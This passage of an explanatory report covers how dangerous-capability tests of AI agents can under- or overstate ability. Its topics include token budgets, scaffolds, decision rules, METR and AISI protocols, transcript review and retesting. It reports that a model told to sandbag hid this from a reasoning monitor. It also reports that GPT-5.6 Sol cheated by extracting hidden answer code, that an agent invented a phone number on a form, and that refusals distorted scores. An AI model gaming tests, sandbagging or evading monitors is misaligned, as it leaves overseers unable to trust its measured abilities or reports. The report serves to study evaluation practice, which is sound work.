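The results are compatible, because an agent can break into some well-protected products and fail against others. Seven failures are also a small sample. If Astra could break into 35% of targets like these, it would still fail against all seven about 5% of the time. But Irregular's results are relevant to the word "many", because they suggest that in September there were still important targets that Astra couldn't break into, at least in that set-up.

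The single tasks would have been a poor basis for choosing between High and Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but a threshold of 80% on Irregular's network or exploitation tasks would have put Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

There was less evidence for the second Critical condition, a complete attack on a hardened target. Astra still failed many attempts at Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and often failed to avoid detection. AISI's later results on Zero Energy add evidence that Astra meets this condition, although nobody was defending that network. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether Astra met it, since either condition is enough for a Critical rating.

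### How under-elicitation changes a declared level

Whether Astra crossed the threshold on one biology test in its system card depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

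Astra's real ability probably lies between the two figures. OpenAI used the higher one as a cautious upper bound. With refusals counted this way, Astra scored above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company said laboratory trials might later change that conclusion.

Scaffolds can have just as large an effect. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the 21 ExploitBench tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved. Changing only the scaffold raised its score from 32.4% to 67.0%, with the same limit of 2,000 turns. If a developer had set a threshold anywhere between those scores, the scaffold would have determined the model's risk level.

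The token budget can also determine whether a score reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer will declare that a model has reached a dangerous level if it solves 20% of a set of tasks. If the model solves 5% with 2 million tokens per attempt and would solve 30% with 50 million, it would cross the threshold only when tested with the larger budget.

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points, the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling and crosses the threshold at roughly 14 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, it would score 17.5%, which is below the threshold.

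An ordinary confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs but not for what the model could do with more tokens. If the test had 40 tasks, a score of 5% would mean two successes, and the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 17%. The tester could be quite confident that the score was below 20%, but only for a budget of 2 million tokens.

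A model might also score low on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to hide this, and a monitor reading its written reasoning then caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it sandbags by choice, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

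### Two decision rules

OpenAI's statements in August and September applied different standards of proof. Under a "shown to be capable" rule, a developer declares a risk level once the evidence shows the model has reached it. Under a "cannot be ruled out" rule, the developer acts as if the model has reached the level unless the evidence shows it hasn't.

If s is the measured score, T the threshold and m a safety margin for better elicitation, the two rules are roughly

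shown to be capable: declare the level if s ≥ T

cannot be ruled out: declare the level if s + m ≥ T

In the example with 2 million tokens, s is 5% and T is 20%, so the first rule misses the danger. The second rule catches it only if the margin is at least 15 points. If the margin were the 8 points that METR gained by improving its GPT-4 agent, the total would be 13%, and the second rule would miss the danger too. A tester who had plotted the capability curve would see that the score was still rising and have a reason to use a larger margin.

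The better rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A developer that wrongly declares a level pays for unnecessary safeguards and delays, while one that wrongly fails to declare it leaves a dangerous model poorly protected. If p is the probability that the model has reached the level, precautions are worth taking when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worth taking once p is above about 5%. Waiting for proof would then usually be a mistake.

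Astra illustrates the case for acting on a warning before it is confirmed. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls, only a few weeks after other models had broken out of one of its tests. A more cautious response to a false warning would have meant pausing some work and tightening security unnecessarily for those 25 days. The case for caution is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them once they are released.

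False alarms cause problems beyond delay. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Also, if developers can never rule out a risk level, every new model will end up at that level, and it will no longer distinguish one model from another.

The rules also give developers different incentives. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger can get a lower risk level by testing weakly, while one that has to rule the danger out has a reason to test thoroughly, because weak testing would leave it with the higher level.

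In biology, OpenAI came closer to applying the "shown to be capable" rule at the top level, Critical, than at the lower one. Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four of the current tests for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI described three of those thresholds as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. The cautious rule would require OpenAI to allow for the chance that the thresholds were too high or the elicitation too weak.

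### What frameworks and the EU code require

Under OpenAI's framework, testers should approximate what the attackers OpenAI has in mind could get out of the model. They should use the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available, and train the model further if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI also says it will reassess its evaluations as elicitation improves, but the framework sets no token budget.

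Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level, and an April 2026 update added a further set of levels in some areas. The alert thresholds in its hacking tests are also meant to prompt early action. An early alert leaves some room for under-elicitation, but it can still come too late if the test misses most of what the model can do.

The European Union's code of practice has a more explicit rule, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must match what attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further.

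Following the code is optional, because companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In May, OpenAI had published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

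A "state-of-the-art" standard has the advantage of becoming stricter as methods improve, but it is hard to enforce. Two testers could both claim to meet it while one allowed 2 million tokens and the other 50 million, and in the example above they would reach opposite conclusions.

### Writing budgets into the rules

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown argues that models' performance increasingly depends on how much computing power people use to run them, and that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Brown proposes that developers instead plot performance against computing power and update their preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

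McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting ability at a range of budgets, and comparing model generations only over the same range. This would also address a weakness in the EU's rules. The AI Act decides which models need the strictest oversight partly by whether their training used more than 10^25 operations. That measure doesn't account for how much computing someone later uses to run the model.

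OpenAI already does part of what Brown proposes. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, it reports Astra's success rate at different numbers of output tokens. But these results alone don't determine Astra's declared risk level. A framework would also need a rule for which of them to use.

A fixed number of tokens would soon be out of date, so the framework should probably name an attacker and a sum of money instead. The developer would still have to decide which attacker matters.

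Agents also don't necessarily use a larger budget. In the original set-up that Kang and colleagues tested, 92.7% of MiMo's runs across the full benchmark ended before the turn limit because the agent stopped working. A developer could therefore comply with a budget rule and still under-elicit the model. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover how many tokens agents actually used and why their attempts ended.

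### Outdated models in academic research

Much academic research tests weaker models, which limits its use as a check on developers' own assessments. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used an Epoch AI index of general ability to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

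The typical paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year. But only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the lag was only 3.52 points. It is fairly clear that academic tests lag behind, but much less certain by how much.

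Many papers also left out details of the test set-up. Among those that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader could easily take a failure by a small, cheap model with no tools as evidence about the best systems.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small handicaps can add up. If nine features of a set-up each independently reduce performance by 5%, only 63% of it remains. They acknowledge that real effects are not independent, because a better scaffold can partly make up for a missing tool.

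They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and set-up, and want journals and funders to require it. Their audit didn't cover dangerous-capability evaluations, and they didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many negative findings would change with a stronger model or better elicitation. The checklist would at least let readers see which findings need retesting.

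## How to check that a simplified test is still valid

Re-validation means checking again, after models or tools have changed, that a test still supports the conclusion people drew from it. In 2024 this happened more or less by chance. Two Google researchers reran Meta's exploitation test because they thought it was unfair, and Palisade beat the score DeepMind had published nine months earlier on a beginner hacking benchmark. METR and AISI have proposed ways to re-validate tests deliberately, starting before anyone records a score.

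### Keeping some tasks back

METR's March 2024 guidelines use two sets of tasks so that practice doesn't inflate scores. Evaluators improve the agent on development tasks and then score it on held-out tasks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers try things out by hand on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is mainly for tests in which a model answers questions, but many of its practices also apply to agents.

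Keeping back tasks for scoring is difficult when there aren't many. AISI's hacking suite had 71 puzzles, so keeping back a quarter would leave about 18 for scoring. If an agent solved nine of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 71%. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each set matters more.

### Improving the agent

METR asks evaluators to start with the best scaffold available, which should include at least a command line, room to reason and some way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should report the highest-scoring one. They then look at why the agent fails on the development tasks, fix the most important causes and try again. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five biggest if new types keep appearing.

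AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, is a checklist for the same stage. Researchers first establish a baseline, to measure how much each change helps, and run a small pilot study. They check that no answers have leaked into the material used for tuning, fix any glaring failures, and record both what worked and what didn't. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

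AISI also matches its elicitation effort to the attacker. Criminals differ in how well they can build an agent, judge its output and pay for computing, so a score obtained by a team of specialists may overstate what some criminals could achieve but be about right for others.

If the score rises during this stage, the first set-up under-elicited the model. Once it stops rising, the evaluators may have reached the model's limit or run out of ideas for improving the set-up.

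### Choosing a token budget

METR's companion protocol sets a generous computing budget for each task, at least twice what a person would charge to do it. If human labour costs $120 an hour, the budget for the longest task in AISI's hacking suite would be at least $2,880, far more than any of AISI's attempts cost in March 2026.

AISI's "minimum informative budgets" would depend on the model's results instead. AISI is still working out the details, but it plans to find these budgets by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Such a budget would help testers tell whether a model can't do a task or ran out of tokens, but only for the scaffold they used. As the budget grows, a model's results may level off early with a scaffold that doesn't keep good track of earlier work, while the same model might keep improving with a better one.

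### Sorting the failures

Once the agent has attempted the held-out tasks, someone needs to find out why it failed. METR divides failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
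| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and count what remains |

A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. A tradeoff is also easy to fix on one task, but the same fix might hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks its work less often will save tokens but make more mistakes.

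METR suggests that an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The failure should also recur in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that a task is easier than it is. Refusals count as spurious, since a little further training would probably remove them. Giving up with plenty of tokens left also counts, and most of the runs by the open-weight model MiMo on ExploitBench ended this way in the original scaffold.

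Sorting the failures still takes judgement. METR classes giving up on the whole task as spurious but abandoning one approach too quickly as a tradeoff, and it may be unclear from a log which happened. METR acknowledges that the method takes a lot of labour and can err in both directions. Evaluators will overestimate the model if they treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easy fix.

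When METR published the guidelines, it had not used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as described. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR later used several of the steps for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or needed something the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without changing how they compared. METR points out that this correction is biased upwards because it looked for faults only in failed runs.

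METR also tried other scaffolds. OpenAI's Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffold, with an estimated horizon of under an hour, although the two ran on slightly different tasks. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, but using more than 5 million made only a modest difference. These checks are reasonable evidence that METR hadn't missed an easy improvement, but they don't test whether the three types of failure are the right ones.

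### What the transcripts can reveal

A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, its commands and their results. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examined 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times.

One model, which AISI calls B4, didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and these were counted in the pass rate as failures to solve the puzzles. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were variations on an apology and a refusal. It typically sent them through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

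Other models gave up more gradually. They declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries without running any more commands. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to high.

AISI couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had refused. If a model solves the puzzle in 20% of all runs but refuses in 30%, it succeeds in about 29% of the runs where it doesn't refuse. Testers can't assume it would do equally well in the rest, because it might refuse harder puzzles more often, or easier ones. The transcripts show that the score is unreliable, but to get a better one, testers have to stop the model from refusing and run the test again.

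People can't read thousands of these records, some as long as a novel, so AISI used keyword searches and a second language model to look for particular behaviour. Running one check on 90 failed attempts cost about £30, so running it on all 6,390 attempts would cost about £2,100, or less if successful attempts are shorter. AISI only spot-checked the second model's labels, and it recommends confirming any problem by more than one method. It has since helped build Inspect Scout, a free tool for this work, and describes a seven-step procedure for using it.

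### Checking the successes too

An agent can also get a high score by cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in CAISI's own tests. For some recent models, how evaluators treat cheating affects the result more than any other decision they make.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

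| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Excluding the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

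For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The same suite and much the same method therefore stopped producing a usable estimate within about seven months. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

### Repeated runs and a safety margin

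Chance also affects scores, so a score just below a threshold may be weak evidence that the model is below it. Under METR's protocol, evaluators who want to show that a model is below a threshold must repeat all the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it. If they don't want to pay for more runs, they have to treat the model as above the threshold. They also need to correct for checking the results several times, because each check is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck.

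The next step is to add a safety margin for possible improvements after the test. METR's protocol adjusts the score according to the action the developer is considering. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should allow for further training by outsiders, and one that plans to train a larger model should allow for the larger model's abilities.

Nobody has a reliable formula for the size of the margin. METR's attempt to improve a GPT-4 agent gave a rough figure, but most of the tasks were unrelated to hacking or weapons. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR instead extrapolated from past progress. Using pessimistic estimates of the model's current horizon and the rate of growth, it projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to pose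 the catastrophic risks under assessment.

METR's 2024 guidelines recommend checking such projections later, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result allows that check. The model's horizon in June 2026 was still below the bound projected for April if cheating counted as failure, but far above it if cheating was left out. The projection may have held, but METR's tasks can no longer establish whether it did.

### Asking another team to do better

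Evaluators are bad at spotting what they have overlooked. METR's guidelines ask them to state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the agent's performance, and ideally a second team then tries to prove them wrong. To do that, the second team would have to beat the evaluators' score on the held-out tasks without having practised on them.

Google and Palisade did roughly this to Meta's and DeepMind's tests without being asked. In November 2024, AISI announced a bounty for new tests or better scaffolds from outsiders.

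If a second team succeeds where the first failed, the first score was too low. If the second team also fails, how reassuring that is depends on the team's skill, and two teams from the same field may overlook the same method. The second team also needs to know what the developer knows. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR had to trust that this was true.

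### Open-world evaluations

None of these steps shows whether the tasks themselves resemble the real job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose comparing closed tests with a few long, messy tasks, often in real settings. They call these open-world evaluations and describe them by five features:

- The agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
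- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many connected steps.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
- People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent.
- The result comes mainly from reading the agent's logs, not from an average score.

An evaluation doesn't need all five. Kapoor and colleagues include an Anthropic experiment in which agents in a closed environment wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into software a computer can run) for about $20,000.

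They argue that closed tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Anything precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, which can make models look better than they are. An agent can also look worse than it is when it fails because of a website's anti-robot check or a limit on how often it may connect.

For their own first trial, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the certificates, forms and privacy policy. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

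People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of the interventions, and the agent caused one when it forgot where to find some login details. An automatic test might have counted all five as the agent's failures.

The logs also contained information that the final result didn't. Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up. The agent also found a way to check on Apple's review that cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The approved app had a sound switch that did nothing, so passing Apple's review didn't prove that the work was good.

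This trial shows that an agent can get an app published with very little help, but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues say that such evaluations can't rank models, because one model's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another model's. Other researchers can't easily reproduce these evaluations, and it can be hard to tell how much the people who helped contributed to the result.

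Testers can't try out dangerous abilities on a real hospital or power company. OpenAI's trials of Astra on a browser and an operating system came fairly close, with two real products, many hours of work and experts watching. If an agent fails most of a puzzle suite but succeeds in a trial like that, the puzzles understate what it can do. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the puzzles may be too easy or the agent may have been unlucky in its single attempt at the realistic task.

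### When to run the test again

The most obvious reason to rerun a test is a new model, which may also need a different set-up. AISI's old budget of 2.5 million tokens was too small for models released from November 2025 onwards, and testers who kept that limit could not have known it was too small from the scores alone.

A better scaffold or tool is a reason to retest models that are already in use. Users can now do more with the same weights, so the old result no longer describes the risk. If the weights are public, retesting can't undo the release, but testers can still use the new results to warn network defenders. Further training can also make an old result out of date, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook K3 at hacking within about three months.

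Cheaper computing alone can change the result, because when the price halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens. If a model gains 3 percentage points each time its tokens double, evaluators would have to add 3 points to the result of a test based on what a particular attacker can afford each time the price halves.

Finally, a result should have an expiry date, because evaluators may not hear about every new tool. METR limited its conclusions about OpenAI's models to the following six months. Fast-moving fields such as hacking may need a shorter period.

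It is better to set these triggers in advance. METR warns that once a model has crossed a threshold, developers may face intense pressure to design new tests that give the result they want. A developer that retests only after a worrying score will get some lower scores by chance and will never discover when a reassuring score was wrong.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 100 held-out hacking tasks and will add safeguards if a model solves at least 60% of them. It chose 60% because no earlier model that scored below 60% had taken over its simulated company network. These figures are invented.

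A new model solves 43% of the tasks with 25 million tokens per attempt and 46% with 50 million. The developer could report that the model is well below the threshold, even though its score is still rising with the number of tokens. A gain of 3 points from one doubling is about 10 points per tenfold increase, ten times the rate at which McFadyen and colleagues would say that a curve had flattened. If the rise continued, the model would reach 56% at 500 million tokens.

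The evaluators then read the transcripts of the 54 failures. They class 35 as real and 13 as tradeoffs, mostly cases where the agent's summary of its work left out a password it needed later. The other six, four refusals and two crashes, are spurious. The evaluators fix these problems and rerun the six tasks, and the agent solves four. They also read the transcripts of the 46 original successes and find two in which the agent copied the flag from a file that someone had left behind. Counting those two as failures brings the score to 48%.

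Next, a second team uses only the development tasks to build a stronger scaffold that keeps complete notes in a file. On the held-out tasks, with the same corrections, the model now scores 55% at 25 million tokens and 57% at 50 million.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, 25 million tokens | 43% |
| Original scaffold, 50 million tokens | 46% |
| The same, after correcting failures and successes | 48% |
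| Stronger scaffold, 50 million tokens | 57% |
| Stronger scaffold, projected to 500 million tokens | 64% |

With the stronger scaffold, the curve rises by about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens and would pass 60% at around 140 million tokens. That would cost roughly $30 an attempt at the average price AISI paid in March 2026.

The developer also runs the model on its harder test, the simulated network, and the model takes over the network in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But the two successes undermine the threshold, which relied on models scoring below 60% being unable to take over the network.

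The developer should therefore report a range of 48% to 57% at 50 million tokens, depending on the scaffold, and say that the score is still rising. It can give 64% as a projection for ten times that budget, but not as a ceiling. It should report the two complete attacks alongside the range and add the safeguards.

If the model had failed all ten attempts on the network, the developer would have had more reason to keep the threshold. Even then, the model's true success rate could have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

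### Cost

The strongest practical objection is that few testers have the time and money for all these checks. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A developer may want to release a model sooner than that, and an outside group may never have that much money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test can count as good practice, and which steps a tester with little money should prioritize.

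Much of the cost is people's time. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, running 100 tasks at 50 million tokens would cost about $1,000, so the developer in the example could pay for several rounds. The staff time needed to build a second scaffold and read the failures would probably cost much more.

Testers can save some money by being selective about what they repeat. AISI points out that running every task a fixed number of times wastes money on tasks whose results are already clear and leaves too little for the uncertain ones. Its free tool optstop stops running a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers could also reserve the full procedure for models near a threshold, but they would need to define "near" carefully, since the model in the example started 14 points below the threshold.

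### Overfitting and undiscovered methods

The more work evaluators put into an agent, the more likely they are to overfit it to the development tasks. METR treats a much higher score on those tasks than on the held-out ones as a warning sign. It also suggests trying a less specialised agent, because overfitting can lower the held-out score as well as inflate the development score.

Held-out tasks also become less useful once evaluators have read the transcripts, because anything the evaluators build afterwards may reflect what they learned about the tasks. A developer that retests several times will need new tasks or a team that hasn't seen the old ones.

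Some specialisation is realistic, though, because an attacker can tune an agent for the kind of system they want to break into. The concern is a score that depends on quirks of the test, such as a standard location for the flags.

Checks cannot prove that no better method exists. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public models it had tested, but said it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. These checks would also fail if a model deliberately underperformed, because they all depend on the model trying to succeed.

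Evaluators can report how hard they tried to raise a model's score. A reader who is told only that the model scored 46% can't judge whether someone else could reach 60%. If the report adds that two teams spent six weeks on the problem, tried four scaffolds and saw no gain from the last tenfold increase in tokens, the reader has reason to think 60% is much less likely. The next team also has a specific record of effort to try to beat.
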